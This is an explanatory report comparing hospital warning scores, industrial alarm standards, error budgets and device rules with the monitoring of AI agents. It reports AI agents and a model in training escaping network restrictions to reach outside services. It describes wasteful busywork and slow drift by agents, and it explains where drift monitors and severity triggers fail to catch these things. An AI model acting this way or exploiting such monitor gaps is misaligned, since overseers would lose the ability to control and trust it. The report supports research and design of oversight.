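MERIT tested medical emergency teams, which ward staff in Australian hospitals could call before a patient's heart stopped. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of baseline measurement, four months of training and six months with the teams in operation. Hospitals with a team had 5.3 adverse events per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.9 in hospitals without one.

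MERIT is weak evidence about adding up signals, because staff did not calculate a total. They called the team if any one sign passed an extreme limit or if they were seriously worried about a patient. The trial also counted every unplanned admission to intensive care as an adverse event, even if the team had recognised a dangerously ill patient early and the transfer saved the patient's life.

The teams may also have been called too rarely to make a difference. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* compares MERIT's 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions with 48.7 per 1,000 surgical patients at a single hospital where long-term mortality fell. That hospital had spent 12 months preparing its staff, while MERIT allowed four. According to the same paper, MERIT included too few hospitals to detect an effect reliably, given how much the hospitals varied.

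EPOCH came closer to testing a score. Its protocol, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, required hospitals that did not already use a severity score on their wards. Half would introduce one and the rest would not. After adjustment, the odds of death were almost identical in the two groups, but the plausible range ran from 39% lower to 69% higher with the score. Deaths were so rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 discharges, that even this large trial could have missed a substantial benefit. *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores to predict critical deterioration* makes a similar criticism of the choice of outcome.

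EPOCH did find that children reached intensive care late and already very ill less often with the score (0.50 cases per 1,000 patient-days) than without it (0.84). This was a secondary outcome, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in deaths would have been, but it is closer to what the score was supposed to change.

Escobar and colleagues studied an automated system at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. The software calculated each patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Nurses in a remote centre reviewed the alerts and contacted the hospital's response team. The study compared these patients with others who reached the same risk level at hospitals where the system was not yet sending alerts, so it measured the effect of acting on the score. Because the hospitals did not start the alerts in random order, other improvements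 during the rollout could explain part of the difference between the groups.

### Nurses' concern as a signal

The CONCERN software used a different kind of weak signal, nurses' worry about a patient. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses often record their worries in comments that colleagues rarely read. A worried nurse may also take extra measurements before any vital sign is clearly abnormal. CONCERN looks for these patterns in the records and shows the whole care team a risk score.

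The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unplanned transfers to intensive care among the harms the system was meant to reduce. These transfers rose while deaths fell, most likely because staff moved sick patients sooner. Such earlier transfers are also why MERIT's combined outcome was a poor choice. A fall of about a third in the risk of death is very large for a change to what clinicians see on a screen, and another trial should confirm it before hospitals rely on it.

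### The score, the team and the calendar

MERIT added a team without a summed score, while EPOCH and CONCERN added a score to their hospitals' existing responses. Escobar and colleagues tested a score and a team together. To measure the benefit of adding up signs, a study would need to compare a summed score with single-sign limits while keeping the same team, and none of the four did this. EPOCH also introduced a new chart and advice on care with its score, so even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown that adding up the signs was the cause.

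Studies without random assignment tend to be more favourable. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, used administrative records from hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria and found lower mortality after emergency teams had been in service for two years. They adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and the year of admission, but a hospital that introduces a team may also be improving its care in ways that the records do not capture. If the benefit does take two years to appear, however, MERIT's six months of operation were too short to detect it.

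Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker still. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) note in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that most studies of electronic scores used this design, and that other events at the same time can distort the result. If a hospital hires more nurses in the month it installs the software, the comparison can't separate the nurses' effect from the software's. Bonnici and colleagues planned a stepped-wedge study instead, in which groups switch to the new system at different times, so researchers can compare groups that have switched with those that have not.

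### An agent that drifts without breaking a rule

An AI agent drifts when its behaviour gradually moves away from what its user or operator authorised. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated this with a program that chose among six tools at random. In one scenario, 75% of its choices were safe at first, such as reading data. From step 50, the simulation slowly changed the odds until 75% were moderately risky, such as writing or sending data. In a second scenario, the agent delegated work through longer and longer chains of other agents. A third imitated the effect of a changed prompt by shifting the choices towards both moderately and highly risky tools.

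Each scenario ran for 1,000 steps. Rules that checked each action separately never fired, but nothing the simulated agent did could have triggered them. They banned only two tools, which the agent didn't have, and chains longer than ten, while its longest chain was five. The experiment illustrates how an agent can drift without breaking its rules, but it doesn't show how often real rules miss drift.

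Fernandez also offers a proof that such rules cannot determine whether a whole run is still acceptable. The central idea is that if an acceptable run and a drifted run both contain only permitted actions, both produce an empty list of violations, so nobody can tell them apart from the list. The proof does not cover rules about totals, such as a cap on the share of write actions in the last 50 steps.

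A second monitor compared the agent's behaviour with a fixed record of the agent's first 50 steps. Its deviation score gave 40% of the weight to changes in the mix of tools, 35% to the tools' average riskiness and 25% to changes in chain length. The alert threshold was 0.20.

| Scenario | Step at which the score reached 0.20 | Steps since the drift began |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier tools | 794 | 744 |
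| Longer chains | 336 | 286 |
| Changed prompt | 802 | 752 |

If the first scenario's drift was spread evenly over the run, nearly four-fifths of it had occurred before the monitor raised an alert. A lower limit would have caught the drift sooner, but perhaps with many more false alarms. Fernandez reports no false alarm rate and ran each long scenario only once. In a shorter run, the first 50 steps, before any drift, scored 0.15 and the last 50 scored 0.22, so the limit lay in the narrow gap between those scores.

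Fernandez repeated the test six times with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. On average, the monitor reached its limit 126 steps after the drift began. These runs also used a scripted stand-in instead of a language model.

### A running total for an agent's steps

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested a monitor on 248 runs of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent used a desktop computer, answered questions about company filings or queried a hospital database. In 80 runs it did its task normally. In 81, the researchers gave it an instruction partway through that took it outside the task. In the other 87, it appeared to make progress but was doing busywork, such as rechecking work it had already finished.

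The monitor uses another language model to answer set questions about each step, such as whether it fits the task the user authorised and whether evidence supports it. Fixed formulas turn the answers into a deviation score for the step, and the monitor adds this to a running total that fades:

new total = 0.85 × old total + latest deviation

The monitor raises an alarm if the latest deviation exceeds 0.75 or the total exceeds 0.65. Some combinations of answers can also trigger an alarm. The table shows the last three steps of two busywork runs.

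| Step | Deviation, volume task | Total | Deviation, finance task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

In the volume task, the agent had to turn a computer's sound up to the maximum. It finished at step 4 but then kept adding confirmation steps. Neither of the next two deviations was large enough to trigger an alarm alone, but their total passed the limit at step 6.

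In the finance task, the agent had its answer by step 5 and then made two cross-checks. The monitor's total peaked at 0.636, just under the limit, and the run ended. A third cross-check that added the same amount would have raised the total to about 0.89. A careful financial analyst might have made the same checks, so it is debatable whether the monitor should have raised an alarm.

The next table gives the results when Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, answered the questions about each step.

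| Tasks | Drifting runs caught | Average delay in steps | Busywork runs caught | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 23 of 24 | 0.83 | 19 of 31 | 1 of 24 |
| Company filings | 25 of 27 | 0.12 | 5 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Hospital database | 30 of 30 | 0.00 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The monitor caught 96% of the drifting runs but only 31% of the busywork runs. He and colleagues explain that a desktop usually shows when a task is finished, so extra steps stand out. When an agent is only reading documents, nothing visible distinguishes a necessary check from a pointless one. GPT-4o did about as well overall. It also caught 78 of the 81 drifting runs, along with 32 of the 87 busywork runs, and raised no false alarms.

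The delays are approximate. When another model independently marked where the drift began in a sample of runs, it chose exactly the same step as the researchers only 63% of the time. The runs also averaged only about eight steps, so the test shows little about drift that takes hundreds of steps.

The monitor raised two false alarms in 80 normal runs, a rate of 2.5%, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 9%. More than two-thirds of the runs in the test had something wrong. If only one run in 1,000 did, about 4% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

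The results also do not show how much the running total contributed. Because the total includes the latest step, any single deviation above 0.65 triggers an alarm, so the separate limit of 0.75 makes no difference. Many of the drifting runs may have contained a deviation that large. In one example, the deviation jumped from 0.00 to 0.93 as soon as the drift began.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that comparing each step with the user's task greatly improves detection, even without adding up scores across steps. He and colleagues tried nine measures of whether a step looked suspicious. The best ranked a drifting example above a normal one about 73% of the time. This rose to 97% to 99% when a language model instead scored how far each step departed from the task and only the worst step in each run was counted.

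### A baseline that flags the wrong agents

A monitor also needs an estimate of how much its readings vary when nothing is wrong. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how a plausible shortcut can make this estimate wrong. The paper proposes a monitor that converts an agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers, then compares the average of the latest 100 lists with the average of an approved sample. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested it on 17 simulated agents, using random numbers in place of real reasoning.

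Two averages will differ a little by chance, and the alert threshold has to allow for this. The chance variation depends on the sample sizes, roughly in proportion to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples. The shortcut of splitting the approved sample in half and measuring the difference between the halves can therefore give the wrong threshold when the monitor compares samples of other sizes.

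| | Highest-risk agents | Lowest-risk agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sample | 500 | 50 |
| Variation between its two halves | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08 |
| Variation between the sample and the latest 100 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.03 |

For the highest-risk agents, the shortcut underestimates normal variation by a third, which makes the threshold so tight that the monitor flags about 90% of healthy agents. For the lowest-risk agents, it overestimates normal variation, and the monitor gave only a mild flag to one agent that had drifted badly.

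When Narayanan and Nagaraj used the correct sample sizes, all ten healthy agents stayed within their thresholds and all seven drifting agents exceeded theirs. This was an easy test because the drifting agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over. Testing smaller drifts would show more about what the monitor can detect. The monitor also reads only the reasoning an agent writes down, which, as Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge, may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

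### Simulated robots with drifting sensors

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied four simulated walking or running robots. Each had a learned model that predicted its next sensor readings, and detectors monitored the gap between predicted and actual readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error, or drift, to the robot's speed readings for the remaining 700. As the rate of drift increased past a certain threshold, the detectors went abruptly from almost never detecting it to almost always detecting it. The exception was one robot whose detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs even when there was almost no drift.

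CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong calls it fundamentally unsuited to this kind of signal because it assumes that the normal pattern stays the same, while the model's prediction errors vary even when the sensors are working properly.

That conclusion may be too strong, because Hong does not give the settings used. With the textbook settings, CUSUM would give at least one false alarm in about 78% of 700-step periods, even on ideal data. Raising its limit from 5 to 8 would cut this to about 7%. CUSUM would give more false alarms on real prediction errors than on ideal data, but a fair test would first tune it to an acceptable false alarm rate.

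No detector detected an error that swung back and forth every 100 steps, partly because the error stayed small. At the same setting, the steady drift ended up 700 times as large as the swinging error's peak. Size can't be the only reason, though, because detectors on one robot detected steady drifts that ended up no larger than the biggest swings they missed.

Hong's explanation that the positive and negative swings cancel out is also incomplete, because the detectors used squared errors, which are never negative. Comparing the speed readings with those from a separate sensor might reveal the swings, but Hong did not test this.

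Monitors that add up evidence can also be too slow to help when a system fails quickly. At one rate of drift, a one-legged robot fell on average about 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. The robot was unstable anyway, and fell in about half of runs with almost no drift.

### From patients to agents

Doctors know the normal range of a pulse from long experience, and that range is stable. Normal ranges don't fit every patient, such as people with chronic lung disease whose oxygen levels are always low, and NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for some of them. An agent's normal behaviour depends on its task and can change overnight if the supplier changes the underlying model. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent after such a change and collecting a new approved sample, with at least 500 runs for a high-risk agent. The monitor from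 He and colleagues avoids part of this problem by comparing each step with the user's request, which stays the same when the model changes.

Hospitals also know which signs tend to come before a death, because they have records of many patients who died. The researchers who studied agents created the drift themselves, so their tests show that a monitor can detect a particular change, but not that the change tends to come before real harm. The warnings at OpenAI, such as the agents' message board and the server outage, were very different from the drift in these tests. Counting how often staff had to investigate the server would have been an equivalent of the CONCERN approach.

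None of the 2026 studies tested what people should do after an alarm. Pausing an agent is easier than treating a patient and seldom does lasting damage. But someone has to find the cause before restarting the agent, as OpenAI's short-lived server repair showed.

Agents are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run the same task thousands of times. A company could randomly assign each run to a monitor that pauses the agent or to one that silently records when it would have done so, much as the software did at Escobar's comparison hospitals. It could then count the harmful actions in each group and the useful work lost to unnecessary pauses.

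## Rules that make someone look at the total

A monitor that adds up weak signals is of little use if staff can dismiss its total as easily as they dismissed each signal. Process plants, internet companies, airlines and medical device makers therefore have rules that require someone to respond to a total or a rate. Most rules for AI so far concern single events.

### Alarm standards in process plants

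ISA's alarm management standard, ISA-18.2, first appeared in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes an almost identical standard, IEC 62682. Its current edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022), covers every alarm that reaches operators through a plant's control system. *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) explains how a plant applies both standards. Dunn and Sands are engineers who helped lead the committees behind them.

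The main step is a review called rationalisation. For every proposed alarm, staff write down what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. They remove any alarm that calls for no action. For the cooling-water pump, the required action might be to check the bearing's temperature within half an hour. An operator who does this each time gathers new evidence that they would miss by only watching the vibration drop back.

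An operator can temporarily suppress an alarm by "shelving" it, according to Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2*. The control system ends the suppression, normally with a timer, so the operator or the next shift has to decide again whether to suppress the alarm.

The plant must also measure its alarms. In ISA's terms, monitoring produces the figures, assessment compares them with targets, and audit also examines working practices. Typical measures include the number of alarms each operator receives in ten minutes and the share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent ones. Older plants may keep some past practices but must still monitor their alarms, according to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*.

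These counts would bring the pump's thirty vibration alarms to an engineer's attention, but as a problem with the alarm system rather than the pump. The engineer might lengthen the on-delay or raise the threshold, which would hide a worn bearing just as the maintenance department's reclassification did. One of the two authors saw reportable incidents at a former employer after a well-known consultancy had "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". The standards' targets apply only to alarms, so removing the pump's notices from the alarm list can also leave nobody responsible for counting them.

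Dunn and Sands also describe a use of the log that concerns the plant's condition. When engineers design safety systems, they estimate how often each dangerous sequence of events will begin. Suppose they assumed that the cooling flow would fail once in ten years, but the low-flow alarm detects three real failures in one year. If that rate continues, the sequence begins 30 times as often as they assumed, and their estimate of the accident risk should rise by the same factor, even if operators handled all three correctly.

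### Error budgets at Google

Large internet services fail a small share of requests all the time. Google's engineers set each service a target, called a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that receives a million requests in that time can fail 1,000 of them.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows why judging short periods one at a time works badly. If software raised an alert after every ten minutes in which at least 0.1% of requests failed, engineers could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the service's reliability target. An on-delay creates a different problem. Suppose an alert requires ten minutes of continuous errors, and the service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The timer resets at each recovery, so the alert never fires, although each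 outage uses up almost 12% of the failures the target allows in a month.

Google instead uses the burn rate, which is the actual error rate divided by the rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Over any period,

share of budget spent = burn rate × hours in the period ÷ hours in the budget

Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 2% of the budget. Google recommends these starting points:

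| Budget spent | Period | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for a working day |

The three-day rule catches slow faults that would look trivial in an hour's data. Google also checks a shorter recent period, such as the last five minutes for the one-hour rule, so that alerts stop soon after a problem ends.

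Error-budget alerts need plenty of traffic. If a service receives only ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of its error budget and pages someone. Google suggests sending artificial requests or pooling related services, but pooling can hide the complete failure of one small service. A company that runs a few AI agents would face the same problem. Error budgets also measure only failures that users have already experienced, so they give no warning of faults that haven't yet affected users.

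*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy for an imaginary game. It requires a team that exceeds its four-week error budget to halt all changes and releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must give the problem top priority in its next quarterly plan. The company's chief technology officer settles disputes about the figures.

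*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a more lenient version with four stages. In one of its hypothetical cases, a change raises a service's error rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, and nobody can find the cause.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The 7-day budget runs out and the on-call reliability engineer gets a ticket |
| 7 | Reliability engineers ask the developers for help |
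| 16 | A first repair goes live and fails |
| 20 | The 30-day budget runs out and releases stop |
| 60 | The 90-day budget runs out and executives assign more staff |

The two policies differ when engineers believe they know the cause. Thurgood's policy halts releases anyway because the budget is gone. Tipton and Bramley's allows releases to continue if the engineers judge that the cause is rare or that they have dealt with it adequately. That saves time when they are right. But the Lion Air engineers and OpenAI's responders also thought they had repaired the fault, so a rule that accepts the team's diagnosis is weakest when the diagnosis is wrong. Tipton and Bramley partly allow for this by escalating problems that recur, even if the error rate returns to normal in between.

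### Fault rates across an airline's fleet

Airlines group pilots' fault reports by aircraft system and divide each system's count by the hours flown. They compare each rate with an alert level, which many airlines set two or three standard deviations above the usual rate. A rate above that level requires an investigation, and a committee of engineering and maintenance staff usually reviews the results. European rules require a reliability programme of this kind for many large aircraft, and American rules require airlines to keep analysing how well their maintenance works.

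Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a month and pilots normally report ten faults in the air-data system, or 1 per 1,000 hours. If faults arrive at random, an alert level set two standard deviations above that rate is about 1.63 per 1,000 hours, so 17 faults in a month would exceed it. That would happen by chance in about 2.7% of months, so a fleet tracking 30 such systems would have at least one false alert in most months.

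One bad aircraft can easily go unnoticed in a fleet-wide rate. If a single aircraft adds four faults to the usual ten, the rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.4. Airlines also track repeat faults, and under a typical rule, a fault goes to senior engineers when it returns three times on the same aircraft within a set number of days. This rule can still fail if the entries use different names for the symptoms, as they did at Lion Air.

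The alert level can also drift. If the airline recalculates it each year from the previous year's faults, it gradually rises as the fleet ages and develops more faults, just as the pump's moving baseline did.

### Non-serious incidents with medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents individually. Article 88 also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. Manufacturers must set out in advance, in their plan for monitoring the device after sale, how they will test for an increase and over what period.

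For example, a maker of drug pumps might expect 20 harmless interruptions per quarter and then record 33. If the rate were steady, 33 or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 quarters, so the increase would be statistically significant by most tests. But if sales had also risen by half, the expected number would be 30, and 33 would be unremarkable.

A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase only if it could also significantly change the balance of the device's benefits and risks, and has led or could lead to unacceptable risks to people. A manufacturer can therefore count correctly and still decide that it has nothing to report. It also sets its own baseline, and a high baseline makes an increase harder to find. But authorities can assess trend reports themselves and require the manufacturer to act, so someone outside the company may look at the total.

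### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system's output, and override or stop the system. An overseer could do all of this while judging each anomaly separately.

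Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider could track minor anomalies as part of this monitoring, but the article does not set an alert level or name the events to count. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for deaths and some other cases. A serious incident is one that has led to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so harmless near misses would not trigger a report, however many there were.

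In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III, which includes Article 14. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter but concern the same high-risk systems, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a grace period for the monitoring requirement.

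The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The guidance could recommend a trend test like the one in Article 88, which already applies to AI software that qualifies as a medical device.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in also set out new rules. Monitoring software reads the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are "expected to pause" the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that it is safe, whereas in June the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

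In August, the pause still depended on people, although OpenAI was working on software to end a test if nobody answered the page. It was also writing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as trying to get past a security boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. The published plan does not require a review after a set number of minor alerts. The monitoring software examines sequences of actions, so it may combine weak signs within one run, but the warnings from May to July came from several runs and teams.

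A real case followed on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It should have stopped automatically, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that its failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Some staff may have assumed that because the run hadn't stopped automatically, it didn't need to be stopped.

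OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar routes. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring software had rated some of them less severe than it should have. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been mistaken for a failure to get out. A trigger based on severity misses events that are rated too low. If some of these cases came before 20 September, a count of every attempt to reach an outside address, whatever its rating, might have exposed the gap sooner.

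OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November the company introduced a central stop system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job now has an identification number, and the software running the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if the stop system fails, it refuses all requests.

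Control Room addresses the delay between deciding to stop jobs and stopping them. Someone still has to decide which jobs to stop, and a series of minor events across many jobs may never prompt that decision. But a central register of jobs would make it easier to count these events and the jobs they came from.

| Rule | What it looks at | Result | Must someone count minor events? |
|---|---|---|---|
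| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Alarm rates and the most frequent alarms | Changes to alarms or equipment | Yes, if they qualify as alarms |
| Google's error budgets | Failed requests | A page, a ticket or a halt to releases | Yes, under company policy |
| Airline reliability programmes | Faults per flight hour and repeat faults | An investigation | Yes |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Non-serious incidents and expected side effects | A report to the authorities | Yes |
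| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's operation | A person can intervene | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data | Depends on the provider's plan | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Each serious incident | A report to the authorities | No |
| OpenAI's rules | The severity of an alert | A page and an expected pause | Not in the published rules |

### Do these rules prevent accidents?

Most of these rules rest on engineering judgement and experience. Dunn and Sands estimate that alarm management returns about 20 times its external cost, but their example is an invented chemical company. They start with $6.4 million in losses that operators could have prevented and assume that better alarms would prevent 70% of them, which they call a reasonable target. The programme costs $150,000 to $200,000, excluding employees' time and travel, so preventing only about 3% of the losses would cover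 it. The calculation assumes that better alarms prevent losses, so it is not evidence that alarm management reduces accidents, though the investment may well be sensible.

Accident reports provide some support. According to exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed poor alarm management among the contributing factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers. But such reports don't cover sites where alarm management was equally poor but no accident happened.

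Burn-rate rules follow from arithmetic, so they will detect when a service is using up its error budget quickly, as long as the service measures its errors correctly. Halting releases at that point plausibly makes the service more reliable, since Thurgood reports that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, but neither policy includes a comparison with teams that kept releasing.

Airlines have an excellent safety record, but the effect of alert levels is hard to isolate because airlines also follow strict training, inspection and aircraft design rules, and nearly all large airlines monitor fault rates. The effect of Article 88 is also hard to isolate, because it covers every manufacturer that sells devices in the EU.

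OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the July incident, and the software alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. The September case is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what would happen. The monitoring detected the problem that time, but the stop failed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alerts.

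The hospital trials come closest to testing whether acting on a combined score saves lives, and their results were mixed.

### Designing a rule for the pump

To apply these practices to its pumps, a factory would first need to make someone responsible for tracking the total number of alerts. A reliability engineer who oversees all the pumps could compare them and spot a bad batch of bearings. The operator on shift is a poor choice because alerts arrive weeks apart and on different shifts. The engineer would need the number of checks as well as the number of alerts, and access to the readings that software had filtered out. Grouping the alerts by pump, by part and by location would reduce the risk that one way of sorting them hides a pattern.

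Each dismissal should also expire, as a shelved alarm does when its timer runs out. The factory could also reopen a dismissal when further alerts cast doubt on the explanation for it. Suppose a pump in good condition averages two alerts a month, a worn one averages six, and the alerts arrive at random. The table shows what would happen if the engineer reviewed every pump that reached a given number of alerts in a month.

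| Alerts that trigger a review | Reviews of sound pumps per month, out of 1,000 | Chance of reviewing a worn pump in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 17 | 55% |
| 7 | About 5 | 39% |
| 8 | About 1 | 26% |

With a limit of seven, a worn pump would wait about two and a half months on average for a review, which is acceptable only if bearings wear slowly. Some dismissals should expire sooner, when later evidence undermines the reason for them. If an operator blamed earlier alerts on a passing forklift, a new alert on a day when no forklift was running should reopen them.

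The total number of alerts that forces a stop should depend on what a stop and a failure would cost. Suppose stopping the line to inspect the pump costs £20,000, and a worn bearing that nobody inspects will cause £1 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile once the probability of a worn bearing passes 2%. If the odds start at about 1 in 1,000 and each alert doubles them, four alerts raise the probability to 1.6% and five raise it to 3.1%, so the fifth alert should stop the line. If some checks produce no alert, it would take more alerts to justify a stop. Few factories know these figures precisely, but it is easier to agree on a rough limit in advance than when an order is due.

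The rule must also set the conditions for a restart. In Thurgood's policy, the service keeps running while releases stop, so a lower error rate is evidence that the problem has eased. But a pump that is switched off produces no alerts whether its bearing is sound or worn, so someone has to inspect the bearing before the pump is restarted.

Finally, someone outside the operating team should review the dismissals, especially any change to a threshold. The reviewer shouldn't lose a bonus or miss a deadline if the line stops, and needs the authority to keep it stopped. They could check a random sample of dismissals each month, along with every pump that came close to the limit. Google's chief technology officer can settle a dispute between teams but also answers for the company's products. A regulator or an independent board committee is therefore a stronger check where the public bears the risk.

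### Objections

An operator who ignores thirty alerts may also ignore a combined one. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that alerts sent to email "will eventually be ignored", and recommends a page or a ticket for anything that needs a person to act. Operators are less likely to ignore a combined alert if it is rare, is more often correct and shows the events behind it. It can still fail, as the September case showed, because a prompt review does not guarantee a prompt decision. The strongest remedy is to stop by default and require a signed reason to continue. Staff will look for ways round this rule if it often stops work for nothing, so it only suits alerts with few false alarms.

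Counting can also discourage people from reporting. If a team loses the right to release software after 1,000 errors, it has a motive to classify the next one as something else. Thurgood's policy states that it is not a punishment, and it requires a team to work on reliability if misclassified errors would have taken the service over its budget. Automatic records help because nobody has to volunteer them. When only people can supply the information, they need protection. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report unintentional violations. A factory could compare its operators' reports with the raw sensor data. If reports fall while the readings stay the same, people have probably stopped reporting.

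Stop rules take up working time, and some stops will be unnecessary. In Tipton and Bramley's slow-burn case, releases stay blocked for at least 40 days, and they acknowledge that their policy favours development speed. Their approach is reasonable for a service whose failures mostly annoy users. The same delay is easier to justify where a failure could injure people or damage another company.

A partial stop can interrupt less work than a full one. The factory could switch to its spare pump while someone inspects the first, and an AI company could cut an agent's network access while letting it finish work that doesn't need the network. Switching pumps helps only if the spare works, and cutting network access helps only if the agent has no other way out, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used.
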